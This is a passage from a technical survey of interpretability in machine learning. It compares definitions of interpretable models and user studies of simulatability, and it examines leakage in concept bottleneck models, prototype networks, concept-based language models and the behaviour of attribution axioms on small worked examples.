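$$\text{Explainability} = \text{Reasoning}(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Context}).$$

This summary cannot be calculated like a formula. A transparent model supplies information, but a person or an algorithm must still reason about it, given the purpose and what the audience already knows.

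Requirements for the model are separate from requirements for extracting explanations from it. A developer examining the model asks whether people can understand its data, features and operations, and whether it processes information step by step or all at once. A neural network is harder to follow than a decision tree because it combines its inputs all at once, whereas the tree narrows down the cases step by step.

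For explanations, Sokol and Vogt ask whether people can study the model in pieces, where the information in an explanation comes from, and who does the reasoning. The thousand-leaf tree is transparent but too large to understand as a whole. Since it divides into separate paths, an algorithm can extract the one rule that applies to a given person, or compare two neighbouring leaves. Suppose the last question on a path is whether the person has five or more prior arrests, and the tree predicts arrest only if the answer is yes. For someone with five or more, the algorithm can then report that the prediction would have been different with four.

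Such an explanation is post hoc by the usual definition, but it is true of the model because the algorithm extracts it directly from the tree. Sokol and Vogt therefore consider an explanation's source more important than its timing. This explanation is still partial because it covers one person and keeps every other feature fixed.

Sokol and Vogt also criticise Rudin's definition for giving up simulatability and assuming an audience with technical and domain knowledge. The criticism is partly fair. Her definition allows constraints that leave a model far too complex to work through by hand, although her preferred scoring systems are small enough to memorise. The point about the audience applies even to simple models, because people can misread a decision tree they can see in full. They cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people tended to pick the feature in the tree's top question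 as the most important, which it isn't always.

They decline to recommend specific requirements, arguing that these depend on the audience and the application. A developer can therefore use their framework to identify what to consider, but not to certify that a model is interpretable.

### Interpretability as a symmetry

Between August 2025 and June 2026, Pietro Barbiero and a changing group of co-authors tried to write a definition of interpretability that a developer could test. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) starts with a single condition, inference equivariance. A model satisfies it if a person who reasons from the same input, translated into their own terms, always reaches the model's answer.

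Their example is a model with two inputs and one output, none of them labelled yet. An observer guesses that $X_1$ means "is a one", $X_2$ means "is red" and $Y$ means "is even".

| Object | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A zero that is not red | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A one that is not red | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The observer can reach an answer for the zero that is not red in two ways. They can run the model on $(0,0)$, get 1, and translate that into "even". Or they can translate the inputs into "not a one, not red", conclude that the digit is a zero, and work out that it is even. Both ways give the same answer for each of the three objects.

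The table omits the fourth possible input, a red digit one. A model that outputs 1 for that input would match all three rows but wrongly classify a red digit one as even. To be certain, the observer has to check every input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible images of 10 by 10 black or white pixels. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is estimated at around $10^{80}$. Checking every image is still impractical, because a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

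Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept this condition and added three more in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (January 2026). A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property unchanged, as rotating a circle leaves its shape unchanged.

Information invariance makes checking feasible. The model must reduce the input $X$ to a much smaller summary $Z$ that keeps everything relevant to the output, so that $X$ provides no further information about $Y$ once $Z$ is known:

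$$I(Y; X \mid Z) = 0.$$

The risk score depends only on which of three age groups a person belongs to, which of three ranges their number of arrests falls in, and the answer on local ordinances, so there are $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ cases to check. The tree's output depends only on which leaf the input reaches, so there are a thousand cases.

Concept-closure invariance requires the model's terms to apply to the same objects as the user's. Translating "black" as "noir" meets this condition because both words apply to the same things, but translating it as "un" does not. The risk score would violate the condition if a judge took "prior arrests" to mean convictions. A small decision tree that asks about single pixels would also violate it, because people have no concept for the brightness of one pixel.

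Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues consider a model that tends to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Before conversion to a probability, its score is

$$\alpha(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2) + \beta,$$

which equals $\beta$ at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and $\alpha + \beta$ at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A student who can reason only about weighted sums, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, cannot reproduce it. Any weighted sum has the same total over the first pair of points as over the second, but here the totals are $2\beta$ and $2\alpha + 2\beta$. A researcher who also understands the term $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ can reproduce it by giving each input a weight of $\alpha$ and that term a weight of $-2\alpha$. The model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

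In practice, the student could memorise the four answers. The example works only if the student thinks solely in weighted sums, as Barbiero and colleagues assume. Whether the thousand-leaf tree counts as interpretable depends on a similar assumption about what its users can handle.

### From four conditions to three

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, reduced the list in June 2026. They consider a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and require three things:

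- the model's concepts agree with the user's;
- the output depends only on those concepts;
- the model combines the concepts in a way that the user can reason about.

The third condition excludes a rule with a thousand parts joined by "and", even if each part is clear. Inference equivariance is no longer a separate condition, and the requirement that the output depend only on shared concepts replaces information invariance.

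The model and a person now have to agree only on the order of concept scores, not their exact values. If a person judges that enlarging an apple raises its score for "size", the model's score for size must rise too, by any amount.

The condition on the output comes with a measure based on gradients. The output's gradient must be a combination of the concepts' gradients, because otherwise the output could change while every concept stayed the same. For one output and one concept, the size of the violation is

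$$1 - \cos^2\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The lender's model $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$ has the gradient $(2, -3)$. If the shared vocabulary contains only income, the concept's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the violation is $9/13$, or about 0.69. With missed payments as a second concept, the violation is 0. This condition is weaker than the penalty for self-explaining networks, because it does not require the model to state any coefficients.

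The measure does not work for the risk score or the tree. Their outputs change in steps, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere and the general formula divides by zero. A developer would have to test the condition directly by changing things that no concept covers and checking whether the output stays the same.

Barbiero and colleagues rate linear models, decision trees and even optimised sparse trees as failing all three conditions, because these models assume that their inputs are human concepts. This objection is sensible for a tree that works on pixels but too harsh for the risk score, since age and number of arrests are already familiar concepts. They also rate self-explaining networks as failing the condition on the output. The coefficients in such a network can indeed depend on parts of the input that no concept covers.

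### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | Where the user enters | Must the user be able to predict the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton, simulatability | In what counts as a reasonable time | Yes, by following every calculation |
| Rudin and colleagues | In the choice of constraints | Only if the constraints require it |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | In which concepts are interpretable, and how many are few | No |
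| Sokol and Vogt | Throughout, as the audience that must understand | Not necessarily |
| Barbiero and colleagues, August 2025 | As the person whose reasoning must match | Yes, and this is enough |
| Barbiero and colleagues, January 2026 | In every condition except information invariance | Yes, but this is not enough |
| Barbiero and colleagues, June 2026 | In the vocabulary and the functions the user can handle | Not as a separate condition |

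Every proposal mentions people somewhere, so the dispute is about whether a developer can settle the part about people in advance. Barbiero and colleagues argue in the June version that once the assumptions about the user are fixed, interpretability becomes a formal property that needs no user study. This is correct as mathematics, but only evidence about judges can support the assumption that they can reason about a sum of five point values, or that they cannot reason about a tree with a thousand leaves. Sokol and Vogt would add that defendants may differ from judges in what they can reason about.

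Predicting a model's output is a weak test of interpretability if occasional errors are allowed. The August version treats interpretability as a matter of degree, so a model is partly interpretable if the user's reasoning matches it on some inputs. If a bank's model flags 1% of payments as fraudulent, a customer who always guesses "not fraud" agrees with it 99% of the time without knowing anything about how it works. Requiring the user to be right about every input rules out this shortcut, but someone who has memorised all 18 results of the risk score would still pass without knowing that it adds up points. The January version therefore adds conditions on the model's concepts and structure.

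One could also argue for dropping the requirement that a person can predict the model's output. Rudin describes a range of models, from fully transparent ones to ones with light constraints, such as a model whose output must rise with a certain feature. For example, a large neural network could be constrained never to lower its risk estimate when the number of prior arrests goes up. No defendant could calculate its output, so it would fail inference equivariance and simulatability. But a defendant would know for certain that an extra arrest did not lower the estimate. Someone reading the thousand-leaf tree might have to check hundreds of paths to find out whether the same is true of the tree.

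## Do models built to be interpretable meet their own requirements?

Simulatability is the easiest of these requirements to test, because an experimenter can give people a model and an input and check whether they can work out its output. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 1,000 people recruited online. The study used decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums converted into a probability) and neural networks with only three hidden units. The models classified made-up data with two, three or five features, so participants could not use knowledge of the subject to answer. Participants saw each tree as a flow chart. For the other two models, they got worksheets with a step for every multiplication and addition.

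Participants worked out the correct output in 717 of 930 cases for the trees (77%), 592 for logistic regression (64%) and 556 for the neural networks (60%). This ranking agrees with the usual view of which models are interpretable. But the correct answer was "yes" for half the inputs, so guessing would have got about 465 right. Participants did only slightly better with logistic regression, which is commonly called interpretable, than with the neural networks. They were laypeople working through rows of decimals, and a statistician might do much better with the same weights.

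Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction. In one of their trees, an answer five questions down took 17 operations and an answer ten questions down took 32. As the count rose, participants were slower and made more mistakes, both when calculating an output and when predicting how a small change in the input would affect it. The count measures the work behind one prediction, not the size of the model. The balanced tree with a thousand leaves would also need about 32 operations, so by this measure it is no harder than any other tree ten questions deep. Size may also matter less for some models than for others. Slack and colleagues cite experiments by Lage and colleagues with 900 people, in which more complicated sets of rules slowed participants down but did not significantly affect their accuracy.

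Sokol and Vogt report, from the study by Bell and colleagues, a habit of treating a tree's top question as the most important. This habit can mislead even someone who follows every step. Suppose a lender's tree first checks whether an applicant is over 40, then rejects older applicants with two or more missed payments and younger applicants with one or more. Another tree starts with missed payments, rejecting anyone with two or more and accepting anyone with none. It checks age only if the applicant has missed exactly one. The two trees make the same decision for everyone, and age matters only to applicants with one missed payment. But a reader who goes by the top question would call age the most important feature in the first tree and missed payments in the second. The reader's judgement violates implementation invariance, even though both trees are fully visible.

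### Transparency and catching mistakes

People want to understand a model partly so that they can tell when to overrule it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants that tested whether transparency helps with this. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. They saw either the model's weights or only its predictions. All versions gave the same rounded predictions for the apartments in the experiment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

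The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. For each of twelve apartments, the others guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they did not follow those predictions more closely than other people did, although the model was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than people who didn't see them. The second experiment had the same results with prices closer to the US average.

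The other two experiments suggest that the weights distracted people. When participants estimated a price before seeing the model, those who then saw its weights corrected mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, participants who saw the transparent eight-feature model did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices.

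The participants were laypeople, so the results may not carry over to doctors or judges. But the results show that a model can pass a simulatability test without helping people oversee it. A short warning about unusual cases improved error detection more than showing the weights did.

### Do prototypes match what people see?

A part-prototype model has to share its notion of similarity with the reader. In ProtoPNet, an early and influential model of this kind, a neural network turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. If $d$ is the distance between a prototype and a patch, their similarity is

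$$\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The highest similarity anywhere on the grid becomes the prototype's score, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class. During training, the procedure also moves each prototype onto the nearest patch vector from a training image of its class, so that developers can display a real patch as its picture.

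The model compares the vectors of the two patches, and patches that look the same can have different vectors. A reader who sees the patches side by side will still assume that the model matched them because they look alike. The formula also magnifies small differences between vectors. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, identical vectors have a similarity of 9.2, but a squared distance of 0.01 halves this to 4.6.

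Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues that exposed this gap. Compressing an image, or adding noise too faint for people to notice, drastically lowered ProtoPNet's similarity scores. Training on altered images made the scores more stable but reduced accuracy. When other researchers cropped and rotated images, ProtoPNet found different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, kept the same ones. Measuring accuracy alone can miss such problems. In another experiment, large changes in brightness, colour and perspective lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy only slightly.

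*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared three of these models using 22 measures and four image datasets. The table gives some of the results for photographs of 200 bird species. A prototype counts as active for an image if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score for that image.

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active prototypes per image |
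|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

An explanation usually shows only a few prototypes. This omits less than the last column suggests, because ProtoPNet's final layer links each bird species to only about 14 prototypes on average. But fully explaining why the model chose one species over a similar one would involve the prototypes of both.

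PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable when Schlinge and colleagues changed the brightness, contrast and colour of the images, blurred and compressed them, and added noise. This is expected, because PIP-Net is trained to assign two altered views of a patch to the same prototype. In the bird images, which had labelled body parts, the prototypes of all three models tended to cover several parts instead of one. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess what a prototype stood for from a single image, but the closest training image then suggested something else. Better-tuned versions of the models might have clearer prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues had changed the models' settings to make the comparison uniform, and accuracy on the bird and car datasets was up to ten percentage points lower than originally reported.

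### The picture of a prototype is a post hoc explanation

Nauta and Seifert regard the reasoning of a part-prototype model as correct by design, except for the picture of each prototype, which a separate procedure produces by translating a vector back into pixels.

ProtoPNet's original procedure enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and highlights the area with the highest values. On a 7-by-7 grid, each cell covers about 2% of the image, but the network may have used a much larger area to compute that cell's vector. A newer procedure, Prototypical Relevance Propagation, traces the similarity score back to the pixels using a method based on relevance propagation. ProtoPNet was designed to make post hoc explanations unnecessary, but it still relies on an attribution method to show what its parts mean, so its pictures need the same tests as any other heat map.

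The newer procedure has done better in some of these tests. When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance, the similarity score fell faster with the newer procedure's ranking than with the original one. Schlinge and colleagues added noise outside the highlighted area, which should have little effect if that area includes everything relevant. The results were mixed, and best for PIP-Net. Nauta and Seifert warn that deletion tests need adapting for prototypes. If a prototype represents a car tyre, masking one tyre may have no effect because the model can still find the other three.

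### How concept scores leak

Concept bottleneck models avoid the problem of guessing what a part means, because developers train each score to predict a named concept. But the score may carry other information as well, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has to distinguish two bird species, A and B, which both have black wings. The true value of "black wings" is 1 for both, so it reveals nothing about the species. A network trained to predict both concepts and species can still use this score to tell them apart:

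1. The network gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 for species A and 0.7 for species B. Both scores round to 1, so its concept accuracy is perfect.
2. The final layer predicts A if the score is above 0.8 and B otherwise, so its species accuracy is perfect too.
3. The reader sees "black wings" as the reason for both predictions, although the real reason is the difference between 0.9 and 0.7.
4. If an expert looks at a bird of species B, confirms that its wings are black and sets the score to 1, the prediction changes from B to A.

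The last step matters because a main reason to use these models is that experts can correct their concepts. Here, a true statement from the expert makes a correct prediction wrong. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a less clear-cut example, in which the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

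*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced a way to measure leakage. In the version used by Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, the leakage of concept $i$ is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;\, y) - I(c_i;\, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's score, $c_i$ is the true value and $y$ is the class. $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the information needed to identify the class. In the bird example, the score reveals the species completely and the true value reveals nothing, so the leakage is 1.

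*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage for several designs, from one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which passes on a vector for each concept instead of a single number, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. A fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image, not from the concepts, so low leakage does not prove that the concepts explain the prediction.

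The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the final layer uses it. A bottleneck that does this is called hard, while a soft one passes on the scores or vectors themselves. In the example, rounding would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard bottlenecks and more in soft ones.

### Do concept scores respond to the concept?

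Even in a bottleneck without leakage, a concept can represent something other than what its name suggests. Alshami and colleagues tested six models on artificial bird images in which one attribute had been swapped for another. Five of the six had predicted attributes with 95% or 96% accuracy on ordinary photographs, but on the altered images each model detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance.

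A likely reason is that the bird dataset lists the same attributes for every member of a species, even when a photograph hides some of them. A network can then score well by recognising the species and giving its usual attributes. This reverses the explanation, because the model is supposed to infer the species from the attributes.

Heat maps of the concept scores suggest a similar problem. With Grad-CAM, only 26% to 40% of the positive attribution for a bird concept fell on the part of the image that showed it. On a dataset with very small parts, the share was 6% to 7%. Guided Grad-CAM gave a higher share for the birds, 53% to 68%, but it failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, so this is weak evidence that the models use the right part of the image.

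Labels can be wrong from the start if developers generate them with another model to save the cost of human labelling. Barbiero and colleagues showed three widely used vision-language models images of one handwritten digit in deeper and deeper red, and none ranked the images correctly. They asked two of the models which of two images was redder, and the answer could change when the images swapped places. For one of these two models, they then matched each image to the nearest of several reference images sorted by redness. This ranked the images perfectly without retraining, so the model had encoded the shade correctly but failed to use it in its answers.

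### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Researchers often assume that a model must give up some accuracy to be interpretable. Barbiero and colleagues set out the theoretical case for concept models. If $Z$ is the input, $C$ the concepts, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Y$ the correct answer, then

$$I(Y; \hat{Y}) \le I(Y; C) \le I(Y; Z).$$

Neither computing concepts from the input nor computing a prediction from those concepts can add information about the answer. Each step may lose some, especially if the final step has to be simple enough for a person to follow.

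The inequality allows a loss of accuracy but does not require one. Rudin has long argued that simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones on tables of meaningful features. In the apartment experiments, for example, the two-feature model was almost exactly as accurate as the eight-feature one. For images, the loss depends on the list of concepts, as the accuracy figures from Alshami and colleagues show.

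| Dataset | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part (objects with labelled parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (objects with labelled parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

On the bird dataset, which has 112 concepts for 200 species, making a model interpretable barely reduces its accuracy. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a classifier given the true value of every concept reached only about 12% accuracy. The hard bottlenecks come close to that limit.

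The soft bottlenecks exceed the limit by about 60 percentage points, so most of their accuracy must come from information other than the true concept values. These figures indicate that a great deal of leakage remains, although Alshami and colleagues suggest that high concept accuracy limits it in soft models. The leakage score can miss this leakage because it is an average of values calculated separately for each concept. If each of 40 concepts leaked a different 2.5% of the information about the class, the average would be only 0.025, but the concept scores together could identify the class completely.

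### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information missing from the concepts and stays separate from the part of the model that an expert changes when correcting a concept.

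To encourage this separation, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the prediction error after every concept has been set to its true value. The model therefore learns to use correct concepts along with whatever else it has encoded. In one experiment, he gave a bird classifier 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers that could carry other information. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model limited to the 22 concepts, and predicted the concepts about as well as that model did. Its accuracy rose when he corrected its concepts, whereas some leaky models trained without the extra term hardly responded to corrections.

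This refutes the claim that leakage always prevents experts from correcting a model. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species, nearly as many as two training runs of the model without leakage shared (4.5).

That comparison ignores the smaller weights, and 500 of them can add up to a large effect. They must do so here, because the unlabelled numbers raise accuracy by about 26 percentage points. For many birds, the named concepts alone would therefore give a different answer from the model's. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains the task just as partially and is much less accurate. This is a good reason for an ornithologist to prefer the leaky model.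 It is less convincing for a defendant, who needs to know everything that affected the decision, which the model without leakage can show.

### Language models built on readable concepts

Concept lists are even less complete for language, since no short list determines the next word of a story. In June 2026, Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They compared the models by perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

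The model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model. To close the gap, Barbiero and colleagues added a residual, a second component with access to information outside the concepts. In its simplest form, the model becomes

$$f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z),$$

where $F$ uses only the concepts and $r$ is the residual. If the two parts learn together, the residual may take over the task and leave the concepts with little influence. Barbiero and colleagues therefore train $F$ as if it were alone and let $r$ learn only what $F$ misses. Anyone can later switch $r$ off and recover the model that uses concepts alone. They also encourage the full model to respond to a changed concept in the same way as $F$ does.

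This design had the lowest perplexity of the four concept-based models and closed most of the gap. In a model with an unrestricted residual, changing a concept had about a third as much effect on the next token as it did with concepts alone. In this design, the effect was about twice as large as with the unrestricted residual. Activating a group of concepts more than doubled the probability of related tokens.

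No setting that Barbiero and colleagues tested is both fully interpretable and nearly as fluent as the ordinary model. Their conclusions are stronger than this. They call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design, and their abstract states that the new models match ordinary ones without any compromise on interpretability. In the experiments, the new model closed most but not all of the gap, and it used 6.0 million parameters to the ordinary model's 4.2 million. More importantly, their own definition requires the output to depend only on the shared concepts, but the new model's output also depends on the residual. If the concepts add 1 to the score for "apple" and the residual subtracts 3, someone reading the concepts will expect the wrong word. With the residual switched off, the output depends only on the concepts, but perplexity returns to a level close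 to that of the model with concepts alone.

They also examined Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs and the largest concept-based model available at the time. It has about 33,000 concepts that developers defined in advance and 101,000 that emerged in training. They used a version of their gradient measure in which a violation of 0 means full dependence on the concepts and 1 means none. The violation was below 0.1 with the 500 or so most active predefined concepts, but above 0.8 for the step-by-step reasoning that Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, generated alongside its answers.

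Five hundred concepts are still far too many for a person to keep in mind. Barbiero and colleagues restricted Steerling-8B to 16 concepts per prediction, but this made its predictions worse, and they do not recommend it for practical use. Their analysis also left out the 101,000 discovered concepts, so it does not show how much the complete model relies on concepts that people can read.

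## Which general requirements change, drop out or are added?

Gradient methods and interpretable models come closest to each other on a linear model, so a small one is a good place to compare their requirements with the Co-12 list:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1.$$

At the input $(2, 1)$ the output is 5, and at a baseline of zero it is 1. The gradient is $(3, -2)$, which is the same as the model's coefficients. Integrated Gradients multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value and returns $(6, -2)$, which adds up to 4, the change in output from the baseline. The interpretable model's explanation is its formula.

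Most requirements agree here. Removing $x_2$ raises the output from 5 to 7, as its attribution of −2 predicts. The slopes are the same at every input, and anyone can work out an output from the formula. Nielsen and colleagues therefore treat a linear model's parameters as its attributions. But the 3 is a slope, while the 6 is a contribution relative to a baseline of zero. Neither pair of numbers includes the constant 1, which a reader needs to calculate the output.

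### What an interaction changes

Now add a term in which the two features act together:

$$3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_1x_2^2 + 1.$$

The output at $(2, 1)$ becomes 7, which is 6 more than at the baseline. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) shows how three methods treat the interaction $x_1x_2^2$. Gradient times input gives its full value to $x_1$ and twice its value to $x_2$. Integrated Gradients gives one third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$, and Shapley values divide it equally. The interaction is worth 2 at this input, which gives the following numbers for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

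| Calculation | Linear model | With the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, −2 | 4, 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6, −2 | 8, 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6, −2 | 6.67, −0.67 |
| Shapley values | 6, −2 | 7, −1 |
| Output lost by removing one feature | 6, −2 | 8, 0 |
| Change in output from the baseline | 4 | 6 |

In the linear model, every method gives $x_2$ a value of −2. With the interaction, the values range from −1 to 2, and removing $x_2$ has no effect. Each value is calculated correctly. Only Integrated Gradients and Shapley values still add up to the change in output, and neither matches the effect of removing a single feature.

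The formula still fully describes the model, and a reader could derive the whole table from it. But it is harder to use, because $x_2$ no longer has a single coefficient for its effect. Co-12 covers this difficulty under covariate complexity, which favours simple relations between features. The attribution axioms include no similar requirement, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address interactions or the logic a network uses.

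### Completeness and implementation invariance

The attributions $(6, -2)$ satisfy completeness, but the model $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 100$ has the same attributions, so they do not determine the output. The formula does determine the output, and it has full reasoning-completeness, which Nauta and colleagues grant to white-box models by definition. However, its coefficients add up to 1 instead of 4, so they do not satisfy completeness. Nauta and Seifert add "human-output-completeness", which is another name for simulatability.

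Implementation invariance changes meaning too. As an axiom, it requires the same attributions for $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ and $3(x_1 - x_2) + x_2 + 1$, because they are the same function. It does not apply if retraining produces $2.9x_1 - 1.8x_2 + 1.1$, which is a different function. Yet Nauta and Seifert recommend testing implementation invariance by comparing prototypes from models trained with different starting weights or a different order of training data. This tests consistency across retraining, which Dembinsky and colleagues reject as a requirement.

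The strict axiom is harder for interpretable models to satisfy. If a model is its own explanation, two models built differently are different explanations, even if they compute the same function. Linear models with collected terms avoid this problem if their features can vary independently, because the function then determines the coefficients. But different decision trees can compute the same function. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) searched for all trees that performed nearly as well as the best one. On the arrest records of 6,907 people, they found about 12,800 trees on average but only about 2,100 different functions. About 3,900 trees remained after they removed trivial repetitions.

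A common measure of feature importance, based on how well each question in a decision tree separates the classes, can rank features differently in two trees that always give the same outputs. SHAP gives both trees the same values because it uses only their outputs. A post hoc method can therefore satisfy implementation invariance even when the model, used as its own explanation, violates it.

McTavish and colleagues fix this by rewriting each tree as a minimal set of conditions, such as "income is high and no payment is missed", with no order of questions, so that equivalent trees have the same form. They also prove that this form gives a prediction whenever the known features are enough to determine it, a property they call completeness as well. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, found that the simplification can take exponential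 time and memory. It can also give the wrong answer about whether two trees are equivalent unless it meets two constraints, one of which may be hard to guarantee.

### Consistency, stability and sensitivity

In Co-12, consistency compares explanations of identical inputs. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, use the word for a comparison across different images. They draw a box of fixed size around the place where a prototype matches best and note which labelled body parts lie inside it. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of test images of the prototype's class in which part $i$ lies inside the box of prototype $j$, the score for $M$ prototypes is

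$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\max_i a_{ij} \ge \mu\bigr].$$

With a threshold $\mu$ of 0.8, a prototype that lands on the beak in 85 of 100 images counts as consistent, but one that alternates between beak and wing does not. In Co-12, this measure would fall under covariate complexity, because it tests whether a feature keeps one recognisable meaning. The variables of a linear model pass this test automatically, since $x_1$ always refers to the same quantity.

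Their stability score is closer to Co-12's continuity. It is the average share of images in which the box contains the same parts after noise is added. But it depends only on position, so a prototype whose best match stays in place counts as stable even if its similarity score drops sharply.

Researchers still use both scores. *OPAL* (2026), a prototype method for image classification, reports 50.5 for consistency and 75.9 for stability on the standard bird dataset. The rival method LucidPPN has the highest consistency, possibly because it was trained with masks that mark the body parts. Such a score partly measures how much help a model received in learning the parts that the test checks.

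The word "sensitivity" is even less reliable, because it can name a desirable or an undesirable property. Nielsen and colleagues first define it as completeness together with the two sensitivity axioms, which a good method must satisfy. Later they use it for how much an explanation changes when the input changes insignificantly, and a good method should have little of it. In the linear example, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 raises its Integrated Gradients attribution from 6 to 6.3 and leaves the gradient unchanged. Completeness requires this increase, but under the second definition it counts against the method.

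### Requirements met by construction

Nauta and Seifert treat correctness of the reasoning, output-completeness and contrastivity as given for part-prototype models because the explanation is the model ($e = f$). Someone who calculates $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 1 + 1 = 5$ has run the model, so the calculation cannot differ from what the model does. Nauta and colleagues therefore consider fidelity, the rate at which an explanation and a model give the same output, inapplicable to such models and look at predictive accuracy instead.

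Similarly, contrastivity follows if the explanation contains the whole reasoning, because a different class then requires different reasoning and hence a different explanation. With ProtoTree, for example, a user can go back up the tree from the predicted class to the question where a different answer would have led to another class.

This argument covers only what the reader receives. The reader of the linear model receives the whole model, but the reader of a part-prototype model has to trust the network that computes the similarities and the procedure that draws the prototypes. Nauta and Seifert report that, with the original drawing procedure, 35% of ProtoTree's prototypes did not overlap the bird at all. A newer procedure reduced this to 0.5%. A shortened explanation is also no longer identical to the model. In a user study, Kim and colleagues showed participants only the last two prototypes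 of ProtoTree's longer path, to spare them effort.

The condition $e = f$ also does not guarantee that people understand the explanation. In that study, ProtoTree, whose explanations are correct by design, gave participants no advantage over post hoc Grad-CAM heat maps in predicting the model's output. When the model was right, participants predicted its output correctly 43% of the time with ProtoTree and 48% with Grad-CAM, compared with 33% and 36% when it was wrong.

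A recent definition for language models separates what construction can guarantee from what needs testing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires the variables in an explanation to take part in computing the output, a condition it calls nativeness. It also requires agreement. Before anyone changes a variable, the attributions must predict the resulting change in the output to within a tolerance $\xi$:

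$$\bigl|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y\bigr| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ the predicted one. A third condition, validity, admits only changes of a kind that the training supports.

In the linear model, Integrated Gradients predicts that removing $x_2$ will raise the output by 2, which is correct. With the interaction, it predicts a rise of 0.67, but the output stays at 7. The attributions then pass only if the tolerance is at least 0.67. Building the explanation into the model ensures nativeness, but developers still have to measure agreement.

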